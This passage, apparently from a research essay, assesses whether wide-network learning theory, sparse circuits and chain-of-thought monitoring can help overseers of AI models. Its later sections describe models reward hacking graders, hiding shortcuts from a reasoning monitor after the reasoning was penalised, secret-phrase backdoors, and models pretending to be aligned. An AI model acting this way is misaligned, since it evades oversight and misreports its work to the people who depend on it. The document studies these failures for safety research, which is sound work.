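| 3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 51 |

A neuron with h₀ = z₀ grows steadily and one with h₀ = −z₀ shrinks, but the average over neurons follows a single predictable curve. The growth and shrinkage cancel at first order in γ, so the kernel's change begins at order γ². The earlier model with two weights had no such cancellation, so its kernel changed at order γ.

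As γ goes to zero, the rates of change of h and z go to zero, so each neuron keeps its initial h and z. Both kernels then keep their initial values, so the tangent kernel is constant and training reduces to kernel regression, as in the lazy limit.

The same equations explain why feature learning is weak in Roberts and Yaida's theory. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that, for small γ, the relative change in the tangent kernel is proportional to γ²L. The older prefactor of 1/√n is equivalent to setting γ = 1/√n, which makes the change proportional to L/n.

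Bordelon and Pehlevan tested their theory on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 examples with γ = 1. The full theory followed the true loss, but a fixed kernel, the first correction in γ, and the version of the theory that ignores the forward-backward correlation did not. In a nonlinear network with three hidden layers, trained on ten photographs, the predicted and measured kernels agreed almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above.

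So premise 3 needs to be amended, because mean-field theory still needs 1/n to be small, but not γ. In a finite network, the kernels vary between random initializations by about 1/√n, and their average differs from the infinite-width value by about 1/n. These are scaling estimates, and Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation is not entirely rigorous. The derivation also assumes that the number of examples and training steps does not grow with the width.

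### What solving the equations costs

For deep networks, solving the theory requires computing the kernels for every pair of examples and every pair of training steps. With P examples and T steps, this takes memory proportional to P²T² and time proportional to P³T³. Training a network of width n takes time proportional to PTn². Ignoring constant factors, solving the theory is faster than training the network only when n is larger than PT.

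For ten images and 100 steps, PT is 1,000, and the calculation is easy. For 50,000 images and 1,000 steps, PT is 50 million. Each kernel would then have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up about 10 petabytes at four bytes per entry. The calculation would take around 2.5 billion times as long as training a network of width 1,000.

With one hidden layer, only the kernels at equal times are needed, so solving the equations takes much less computation. But solving them with a thousand sampled neurons that share the same errors amounts to training a network of width 1,000. The equations still explain why different random starts give the same result, but mean-field theory is tractable in a weaker sense than kernel regression, where the answer is a formula.

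*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November 2026, still describes the basic method of alternating between sampling neurons and updating kernels. Theorists have found methods that need less computation in special cases. A modified form of gradient descent made infinite-width predictions possible for all of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, solved a simplified attention model in which width and depth contribute separately to the loss.

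Another result is more useful to an overseer. Suppose a ReLU network without bias terms trains on squared error with weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero, until nothing changes. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that its final prediction is

f(x) = Θ(x, X) [Θ(X, X) + λκI]⁻¹ y

where Θ is the tangent kernel at the end of training, λ is the strength of the weight decay, κ is the number of weight layers and I is the identity matrix. Each prediction is again a weighted blend of the training targets, even after strong feature learning. The difference from the lazy case is that nobody knows the kernel before training, so someone has to measure it or solve the mean-field equations for it. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) did the latter for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and reproduced the final distributions of signals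 and gradients across their neurons.

### Whether real networks are close to the limit

Without solving any equations, researchers can check whether networks are near their infinite-width limit by training the same design at several widths and seeing whether the results stop changing as width increases. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) did this under μP in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*.

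| Task | Network | Width at which results nearly settled | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (five million small images) | ResNet, a residual image network | 128 | One pass through the data |
| ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | ResNet | About 512 | Four passes |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | Transformer | About 4,000 | One pass |

All three widths are within the range people use. Besides having similar losses, sufficiently wide networks gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on individual test examples, and had similar feature kernels and attention patterns. In the CIFAR-5M networks, the distribution of signals across neurons started Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian, yet it was almost the same at every large width. A network can therefore leave the Gaussian regime and still be predictable.

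The agreement weakened on harder tasks and with longer training. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks gradually fell behind wide ones, so networks had to be wider to keep matching the limit as training went on. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap. When networks saw the same data repeatedly, their training losses still differed across widths, even among the largest widths tried.

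These gaps also shrank at a different rate than the theory predicts. Perturbation theory around the mean-field limit predicts that the excess loss falls as 1/n on every task. Vyas and colleagues found that it fell as other powers of n, which differed between tasks, and concluded that the theory does not describe the later part of training well. This is a serious problem for an overseer who needs to know the size of the error. The experiment also used the widest network as a stand-in for an infinite one, so it shows that networks converge without showing that anyone can calculate what they converge to.

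Mathematical results since then support part of this picture. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) proves convergence for networks trained under μP, so trained networks of different widths end up close together. It also explains why networks in the standard parameterization are not expected to be close even before training. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the best learning rate for deep linear networks approaches a nonzero constant as width grows.

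In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) trained transformer language models similar to Meta's Llama at several widths under μP. They split the fall in loss into the part due to the few most effective directions of change in each weight matrix and the part due to all the others. The first part accounted for most of the improvement and was nearly the same at every width. The second part grew with width, especially late in training. The split was less clean with Muon, a newer training algorithm, which spread the improvement over many more directions.

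They also built an example that shows results can appear to converge at the widths tested and still change at larger ones. In a small ReLU network trained on synthetic data, the best learning rate held steady up to a width of 8,192 and then shifted abruptly.

The effect of training length is also an open question. Vyas and colleagues caution that their findings hold for a fixed training time, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies the case where width and training time grow together, and describes the theory of that case as still limited.

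### Averages and rare failures

Safety often depends on rare events, but learning mechanics is mainly about averages. Simon and colleagues describe the research they draw on as favoring "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds."

An average loss can hide rare failures almost completely. If a model fails badly on one response in a million, and each failure adds 10 to that response's loss, the average rises by only 0.00001. A prediction accurate to 0.001 would miss that increase.

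This objection is weaker against mean-field theory, which averages over neurons and random starts, not over inputs. It therefore gives a prediction for each input, including unusual ones. The theory of small L/n describes the spread of possible networks, but an overseer has to judge a particular one. This gap is narrower for very wide μP networks, because different random starts lead to nearly the same function. A description of the typical network then also describes the particular one. The variation between starts is about 1/√n, or roughly 1% at GPT-3's width of 12,288, ignoring constants and the growth of errors during training.

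But 1% is a large error for anyone trying to rule out a rare failure, and two findings suggest that the error may be worst where it matters most. First, Ghosh and colleagues found that the part of learning that was stable across widths corresponded to easy examples, while the part that kept changing corresponded to hard examples in the tail of the data. Hard examples aren't necessarily dangerous, but they are likely to include rare situations. The second finding is the late-training gap that Vyas and colleagues observed, for which no general error formula exists.

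Averaging over neurons can also hide a small group that matters. If a harmful response to a secret phrase depended on five neurons out of 10,000, those five would make up 0.05% of the population and would barely affect the kernels on ordinary inputs.

This makes the theory more useful to overseers for comparing models than for certifying them. If the common behavior of μP networks is stable across widths, overseers can study a smaller model and expect much of what they learn about its main features to hold for the larger one. They can't expect the same of rare behavior, which they would have to look for in the large model itself.

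## The case for buying a different kind of transparency

A developer willing to give up some capability for oversight could train a network whose connections people can trace one by one, or a model that writes out its reasoning in plain English, instead of one whose training can be described by solvable equations. The first reason to prefer one of these alternatives is what the equations for wide networks leave out.

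### Whether width theory ignores the data

In online discussions among AI safety researchers, critics argue that results about wide networks hold largely regardless of the training data. The same equations describe a network trained on an encyclopedia and one trained on random characters. If so, these results can't explain behavior that arises only because the data made sense, which includes most of what an overseer worries about.

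Defenders concede this for most work on the lazy limit. A lazy network's predictions depend on its data, but its kernel does not, so two photographs are equally similar whether their labels are correct or shuffled. They reply that mean-field theory does depend on data. In the linear network solved by hand in the previous section, a target of y makes the kernels grow by a factor of √(1 + γ²y²). With γ = 3, the kernels don't change for a target of 0, grow 3.2-fold for a target of 1, and grow 6.1-fold for a target of 2.

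A stronger version of the critics' objection is that data enters the mean-field equations as a parameter, and the equations apply equally to sensible data and garbage. With one hidden layer, they use only the targets and the similarity between each pair of inputs. Suppose a chatbot has learned to flatter its users. Given the full set of training examples, the equations might correctly predict the flattery without showing which feature of those examples caused it. Finding that feature would take a theory of data. Defenders hope that someone will develop one, and that mean-field theory could then be used to apply it to networks.

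This limits explanation more than prediction. An overseer who only wants to know whether a model will flatter people could use a correct prediction without an explanation. But solving the mean-field equations for a realistic dataset takes far more computation than training the network, so for now overseers get neither a prediction nor an explanation.

The same critics doubt the comparison between a network's weights and the molecules of a gas, because a few weights can matter a great deal to a model's behavior, while no single molecule matters to the pressure. Defenders answer that a network with extremely sensitive weights would train poorly. Both could be right if only a handful of weights are important, in which case an overseer would want to find them.

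### A theory for degenerate solutions

Singular learning theory is another mathematical approach, and its advocates focus on data. Hoogland argues in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) that the same architecture trained on different datasets produces completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations.

Classical statistics usually assumes a single best setting of the weights, at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks are degenerate, meaning that the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. In the two-weight model from the first section, doubling a and halving b doesn't change the output. The theory measures degeneracy with the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower for simpler solutions. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ.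 For a loss of w², this volume is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, λ is 1/4.

After P training examples, an idealized Bayesian learner favors the region of weights with the lowest free energy:

F = P × (loss per example) + λ log P

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, and a complicated one has λ = 100 but a loss 0.01 lower. The learner favors the simple solution until it has trained on about 104,000 examples, then switches abruptly to the complicated one. An overseer who could detect such a switch would know that a model had changed how it solves a problem, even though its loss had barely moved.

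This theory requires no restriction on training. But developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian learning, so researchers have to check on real networks whether the predictions hold. Also, λ measures how complicated a solution is, not what it does. Hoogland's example of the safety problem is a model that pretends to be aligned and behaves in training exactly as an aligned model would. A difference in λ might show that the two models work differently, but not which one is pretending.

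### Networks with few connections

Ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

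After each training step, the training program kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction it kept started at 100% and fell over roughly the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. The program was also designed to leave each neuron at least four connections, because neurons with fewer tended to stop working.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. They froze every neuron outside the circuit at its average value and required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct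 answer. The score is the average number of connections per circuit.

The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models with equal overall performance. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

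Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Better software could narrow the gap, but modern chips get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros interfere with that. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they call training frontier models this way infeasible.

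In return, people can sometimes read the algorithm. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second.

A circuit for closing lists gave a more useful result. The model has to close a Python list with either one bracket or two. Its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues saw that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then fail on nested lists. It did, and long lists also made dense models of similar ability fail. The researchers found this failure by studying the circuit, and overseers would like to find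 failures too rare to turn up in tests the same way.

This is still far from auditing a whole model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The main parts of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network. With that many connections, the circuit would have been hard to trace without knowing the task in advance, and an overseer looking for an unknown harmful behavior has no task to start from.

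*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines single weights instead of starting from a task. The researchers switched a weight off, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. A weight passed only if its rule also worked reliably on new text. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed. In a sparse model trained on short stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparsity helps, but even in the model from Gao and colleagues, 85% of the sampled weights had no rule that passed, and any of those weights could be part of a harmful mechanism.

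Developers could also keep the dense model and train a sparse companion for it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's internal representation of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second example worked less well. The researchers suggest training companions only on narrow, important subjects such as deception, which would cost much less than training a sparse model of everything. The overseer would still have to trust that the companion works the way the dense model does.

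### Reasoning that people can read

Many current language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that this gives overseers a rare opportunity, because a second model can read the reasoning and flag signs of planned misbehavior.

They give two reasons to expect the text to be informative. First, a model may tend to write out its reasoning, though training could remove that habit. Second, it may need to do so on hard tasks. In a transformer, signals pass upward through the layers while the model produces each token, and information from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the tokens already written, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language.

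Reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching cheating than checking only its actions and outputs. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, found this when it used the older GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the work.

Unlike testing in advance, monitoring also doesn't require anyone to guess which phrase triggers a harmful plan, because the monitor reads the model's reasoning when someone uses the phrase. Monitoring fails if the harmful response needs no reasoning, or if the model writes innocent reasoning and does the harmful part internally. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and warn that innocent-looking written reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the model can do the task without it.

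They ask developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability and other safety measures. A developer might decide against an architecture that reasons internally, or go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to read during training. But they don't want a fixed rule. They think a developer might reasonably supervise the reasoning directly if doing so made the model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor.

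Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measures how such supervision can go wrong. It analyzes an existing small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that applying the penalty to the reasoning caused the change.

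If shortcuts increased in proportion to those signs, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 460. Someone judging the model only by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicitly training models to write informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had already become less useful. It is not yet clear how well these gains survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade monitoring.

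It is hard to quantify how much capability developers give up by keeping reasoning readable. They give up little while the best models reason in text anyway, and more once a better architecture doesn't. That shift may already be happening. In September 2026, a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) described a technique called "recurrent depth" in OpenAI's Astra model. Models of this kind generally run signals through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so they can take more steps without writing anything down. Safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the paper with Korbak and colleagues, has warned against a race toward models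 that can't be monitored.

### How the options compare

| Option | What developers give up | What an overseer can read | Shown on trained language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy training or a small L/n | Most feature learning, or some freedom over the network's shape | Outputs calculated from equations | Only in part; fine-tuning seems to stay close to the linear regime |
| Singular learning theory | Nothing in training | How complicated a solution is, and when it changes | Its predictions come from an idealized learner and need checking on real models |
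| Weight sparsity | 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same ability | The neurons and connections behind a particular behavior | Yes, on small models trained on Python code or short stories |
| Readable reasoning | Architectures that reason internally, and some ways of supervising the reasoning | Plans that the model writes down | Yes, on frontier models, though the text can leave things out |

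Sparse circuits and readable reasoning can both expose a specific bad mechanism or plan that an average over thousands of neurons would hide. But neither shows how often a model will fail, or how far off an estimate of that rate might be. Mechanistic estimates are meant to provide both by predicting behavior from the weights, without relying on sampled outputs.

Some of these options also conflict with each other. Width theory depends on every neuron summing many small contributions. If a neuron has 4,000 possible inputs and 1 weight in 1,000 stays nonzero, it sums about four, too few for the central limit theorem to be much help. The training also isn't lazy, since most weights have moved all the way from their starting values to zero.

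Readable reasoning is easier to combine with a wide, shallow network, because a model with fewer layers can take fewer steps before it has to produce text. This advantage depends on the depth L, not on the depth-to-width ratio L/n. Doubling a network's width while keeping its depth the same would halve L/n without increasing the model's need to reason in text.

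## What it costs to keep a network's features nearly fixed

The strict version of the restriction keeps a network's features nearly fixed throughout training, while the partial version does so only during fine-tuning. The partial version seems to reduce performance much less. Linear fine-tuning loses little accuracy on simple tasks that the pretrained model can almost do already. The strict version usually reduces performance more, and the best available theory predicts that on hard tasks this extra reduction grows with the scale of training.

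### Why a fixed kernel needs more examples

Suppose each input is a list of d = 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers, and the correct answer is a polynomial of degree p = 4 in only r = 2 weighted sums of them. Anyone who knew the weights in those sums could learn the polynomial from a few dozen examples.

A lazily trained network can't learn which input directions matter. At a standard random start, its kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so every direction counts equally, and lazy training never changes that. To learn a fourth-degree polynomial in 1,000 variables, the network therefore has to search among all polynomials of that degree. Such a polynomial has about 42 billion coefficients, and each example supplies one equation. In general, the number of examples has to grow as d^p, where d is the number of variables and p is the polynomial's degree.

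Feature learning can avoid this. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn such targets from a number of examples that grows only as

d²r + d r^p

Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 2 million examples here, compared with d^p = 1 trillion for the lazy network.

The proof splits training into two stages. After subtracting the part of the target that a straight-line fit can explain, the network takes one large step on its incoming weights. Weight decay in that step exactly cancels the random starting values, leaving only the gradient. For a neuron that started with weights w, the gradient is roughly proportional to Hw, where H is the matrix of the target's average second derivatives. The target doesn't change along the 998 irrelevant directions, so H turns every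 w into a combination of the two relevant ones, and all the neurons then respond to roughly the right features. The d² in the formula comes from having to estimate H's d² entries from data. The second stage trains only the outgoing weights, so the features are fixed again, but they now suit the target.

The proof assumes that all r directions can be recovered from H, which is not true for some targets. For example, if the target is z³ − 3z for a single hidden sum z, its second derivative is 6z, which averages to zero, so the first step does not find the direction of z. For the worst targets of this kind, Damian and colleagues argue heuristically that any network trained by gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples. Feature learning could still have a large advantage on these targets, but their theorem no longer guarantees one.

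They also show that the features are reusable. Learning a second target that depends on the same two sums takes only about r^p further examples, however large d is. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model relies on the same kind of reuse. If the model were pretrained lazily, fine-tuning could reuse only its random starting features, so the strict version could also make fine-tuning require more examples.

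Kernels can do better on real data than in this example. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) finds that kernels need far fewer examples when the inputs vary much more along the relevant directions than along the others. Adding noise to the inputs made the accuracy of kernel methods fall rapidly. Ordinary networks also got worse, but stayed well ahead. How much worse fixed features perform therefore depends on how plainly the raw input displays what matters. Raw text probably doesn't display it very plainly, since one "not" can reverse the meaning of a long sentence.

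### Training the same networks at every richness

Atanasov and colleagues made the most direct comparison of lazy and rich training, varying γ over ten orders of magnitude. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image), ResNets and vision transformers. For each γ they tried a wide range of learning rates, so the lazy networks didn't do worse merely because the learning rate had been chosen for rich ones.

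They wanted to avoid repeating data, as developers of large models mostly do, so they made only one pass through a million computer-generated digits and one through the five million small images of CIFAR-5M. For TinyImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs, they randomly rotated and cropped the images instead.

Accuracy rose with γ and then leveled off. Networks with γ well above 1 matched or beat those with γ = 1 if they trained for long enough. When γ is very large, the loss stays flat for a long time before it begins to fall, so developers who stop training early can get a worse model than they would with a smaller γ.

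The rich networks also improved faster than the lazy ones. On a graph with logarithmic axes, each loss curve eventually approaches a straight line, whose slope shows how quickly further training reduces the loss. The slope was steeper for the rich networks, and kernel theory predicts the shallower slope of the lazy ones. Beyond some value of γ, more richness did not make the slope any steeper. Because the slopes differ, the gap in loss between lazy and rich networks depends on when training stops, so no single number can describe it.

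Damian and colleagues cite an older finding by Arora and colleagues that a kernel method lost more than 20% in accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with a well-tuned deep network.

Atanasov and colleagues also found that lazy networks gave nearly the same outputs as one another, as did rich networks by the end of training, but the two kinds did not agree much with each other. A lazy model would therefore be a poor stand-in for studying a rich one. Rich networks also approached their infinite-width behavior at smaller widths than lazy networks did. Lazy training makes the equations simpler, but they may need a wider network to be accurate.

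Lazy training also requires more numerical precision. When γ is about 0.001, each weight moves by a millionth or less per step. 32-bit numbers near 1 are spaced about a ten-millionth apart, so rounding errors become serious, and Atanasov and colleagues had to switch to 64-bit numbers for smaller γ. They found that a γ of 0.01 or 0.001 was usually lazy enough. Even so, developers do much of the arithmetic for large models in 16-bit formats, which are faster but far coarser, and they might have to give up some of that speed to train lazily.

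### When fixed features do better

But in several experiments on smaller datasets, lazy training, which keeps a network's features nearly fixed, did better than feature learning. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 10,000 images, reusing them until the network fit them all. Lazy training did better for fully connected networks on handwritten digits, letters, pictures of clothing and small photographs. Feature learning did better for a convolutional network on the photographs, and slightly better for a fully connected network when the researchers compressed each digit to ten numbers.

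*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Cagnetta, Vanden-Eijnden and Wyart, 2022) offers an explanation for why a lazy network can generalize better than a rich one. A rich network can fit P examples with at most about P distinct kinds of neuron, however wide it is. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function where it switches on, so the rich network's function consists of linear pieces joined at relatively few creases. A lazy network combines a continuous spread of neurons and produces a smoother function. If the true function is smooth, the rich network fits it less well between the training examples.

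For very smooth targets on a sphere in d dimensions, they calculate that the lazy network's error falls as P^(−2d/(d−1)) and the rich network's as P^(−(d+2)/(d−1)). In five dimensions, these rates are P^(−2.5) and P^(−1.75), so ten times as much data cuts the lazy network's error by a factor of about 316 and the rich network's by about 56. For rough targets, both errors fall at the same rate.

Images have a similar smoothness, because bending a picture slightly doesn't change what it shows. On three standard image collections, Petrini and colleagues compared how much small deformations and random noise of the same size changed a network's output. The lazy networks were consistently less sensitive to the deformations.

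Fresh data and architecture seem to reconcile these results with the sweep. A network that never sees the same example twice has no fixed set of points to build its patchwork around. Atanasov and colleagues also trained fully connected networks, and with fresh data the rich ones did at least as well as the lazy ones. Architecture matters too, since Geiger and colleagues' convolutional network benefited from feature learning even on repeated data. Geiger and colleagues also describe later work on a convolutional network learning digits, in which the error fell with the number of training examples, P, as P^(−1/3) under lazy training and P^(−1/2) under feature learning. At those rates, cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data with lazy training and 100 times as much with feature learning.

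Large language models resemble the sweep more than the exceptions, because they are transformers and their developers seldom repeat the full training set. Fixed features may do less harm in fine-tuning, because developers often make several passes over a small dataset.

### Why the penalty grows with scale

If lazy training has a shallower scaling slope, it needs a growing multiple of the computation as models get larger. This is worse than a constant multiple, such as two, which developers could plan for. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a solvable model that shows how fast the multiple grows.

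A lazy network in effect divides the target into components and learns each at its own fixed speed. We number the components from fastest to slowest and assume that the speed of component k falls as k^(−α) and that the part of the target beyond component k falls as k^(−αβ). The exponent β then measures how well the task suits the network's initial kernel. If β is large, the quickly learned components contain nearly all of the target.

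After t steps, the network has learned the components whose speed is above about 1/t, which are the first t^(1/α) of them. What remains of the loss is therefore

lazy loss ~ t^(−β)

With feature learning, the kernel can grow during training and speed up the components still to come. Bordelon and colleagues call a task hard when β is below 1. The network then never finishes fitting the target with weights of limited size, so its weights and its kernel keep growing. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the kernel grows as t^(1−χ), and the network has learned component k once k^(−α) × t^(2−χ) exceeds about 1. The remaining loss is then t^(−β(2−χ)). Both exponents describe the same loss, so χ = β(2 − χ), which gives

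rich loss ~ t^(−2β/(1+β))

For hard tasks, this exponent is larger than β, and it is nearly 2β when β is close to zero. When β is above 1, the kernel stops growing. Feature learning may still lower the loss by a constant factor, but the exponent is the same as for lazy training.

For example, a ReLU network learning a function on a circle has α = 2. If the strength of the function's k-th wave falls as 1/k, then β = 1/2. The loss falls as t^(−1/2) with lazy training and t^(−2/3) with feature learning. Ignoring constants, lazy training needs 100 million steps to reach the loss that feature learning reaches in a million.

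Computation also depends on the number of parameters, N. A model with N parameters can represent only about the first N components, which leaves a loss of N^(−αβ) however long it trains. If computation C is N × t, the best plan balances this loss against the loss from limited training time. The results are

lazy loss ~ C^(−αβ/(α+1))

rich loss ~ C^(−2αβ/(α(1+β)+2))

Setting the two losses equal shows how much more computation the lazy network needs. The multiplier grows as

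C^(α(1−β)/(α(1+β)+2))

where C is the computation that the rich network uses. For the function on the circle, it grows as C^(1/5).

The table shows what this would mean for α = 2 if lazy training needed twice as much computation in a small run of 10¹⁸ operations.

| Fit to the initial kernel (β) | Loss exponent, lazy | Loss exponent, rich | Multiplier at 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²² | At 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
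| 1 or more | Same as rich | Same as lazy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 2 | 13 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 2 | 43 | 930 |

The small difference between 0.33 and 0.40 turns a factor of 2 into a factor of 80 over eight orders of magnitude. A developer who measured the performance penalty only on small models would badly underestimate it.

These illustrations don't forecast results for language models, because their α and β might be quite different. The solvable model also uses squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas developers of language models usually train with another loss function and adaptive learning rates. But Bordelon and colleagues consider values of β below 1 more typical of real datasets, and their experiments support the theory fairly well. The predicted exponents matched those of ReLU networks learning functions on a circle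 and of networks learning from the million generated digits. On CIFAR-5M, the rich networks first followed the prediction and later improved faster than predicted, so the theory may underestimate how much lazy training gives up.

In the same model, even very slow feature learning eventually takes over on a hard task, which makes it difficult to keep a network lazy. Let g be the parameter that sets how fast the features change. For β = 1/2, feature learning takes over after about g^(−3) steps, ignoring constants. That is a million steps when g = 0.01, and keeping the kernel nearly fixed for 100 million steps would require g to be below about 0.002. A setting that is lazy in a short trial may therefore not be lazy in a full run, so overseers would have to keep measuring the kernel throughout training.

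None of these experiments involved pretraining a large language model lazily. The closest are the vision transformers in the sweep, which reached the lazy limit but learned to classify images. We therefore can't estimate from these results how much capability a frontier language model would lose under the strict version. The evidence still points fairly clearly toward a loss, because lazy networks improved more slowly on fresh data and the theory gives a reason to expect the gap to widen.

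### How linear fine-tuning already is

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned useful features, so it may not need to change them much. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which this is true. If wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving a task before fine-tuning, the remaining errors are small and the weights need to change little. In the limit of large width, fine-tuning then becomes linear with fixed features.

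The experiments tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. To classify a review, for instance, the model completes a short sentence added after the review with either "great" or "terrible". The experiments covered 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples for each possible answer.

Eight of the tasks consistently met the researchers' criteria for linear behavior, but the criteria were loose. A task could pass even if the linear approximation recovered only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, an approximation that reached 75% would pass. An overseer who relied on that approximation would be wrong about many individual answers.

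Malladi and colleagues also solved each task by kernel regression, using the pretrained model's tangent kernel. Comparing these results with ordinary fine-tuning comes closer to measuring how much capability the partial version loses, because the features in kernel regression can't change at all. The table gives results for some of the tasks with 64 examples per answer.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed kernel | Difference in points |
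|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.8 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 94.3% | 93.7% | 0.6 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% | 1.2 |
| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 72.8% | 67.3% | 5.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% | 11.8 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% | 15.4 |

The fixed kernel scored about 4 points lower on average across all 14 tasks. The gap was close to zero for judging sentiment and much larger for several tasks that involve comparing two sentences.

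Part of this gap depends on how researchers phrase the task. The prompt for identifying question types was only a colon, which contained little information about the task. When Malladi and colleagues left out prompts and trained a new output layer, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel reached 16 points on tasks where it had been 3. Better prompts might therefore reduce the performance lost by using linear fine-tuning.

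Keeping features nearly fixed may reduce performance more when there is more training data. On the six tasks with pairs of sentences, the average gap grew from 3.4 points with 16 examples per answer to 5.7 with 64. This is weak evidence because results varied between random samples of examples, but the gap would be expected to grow if extra examples helped a model with flexible features more.

Fine-tuning may also be nonlinear on a task that a fixed kernel can solve. The kernel did well on news topics, but fine-tuning on them with Adam, a popular adaptive training method, was not linear. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for the linear approximation. A developer could restore linearity with a smaller learning rate, but would have to accept lower accuracy or a longer run.

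### One update at a time

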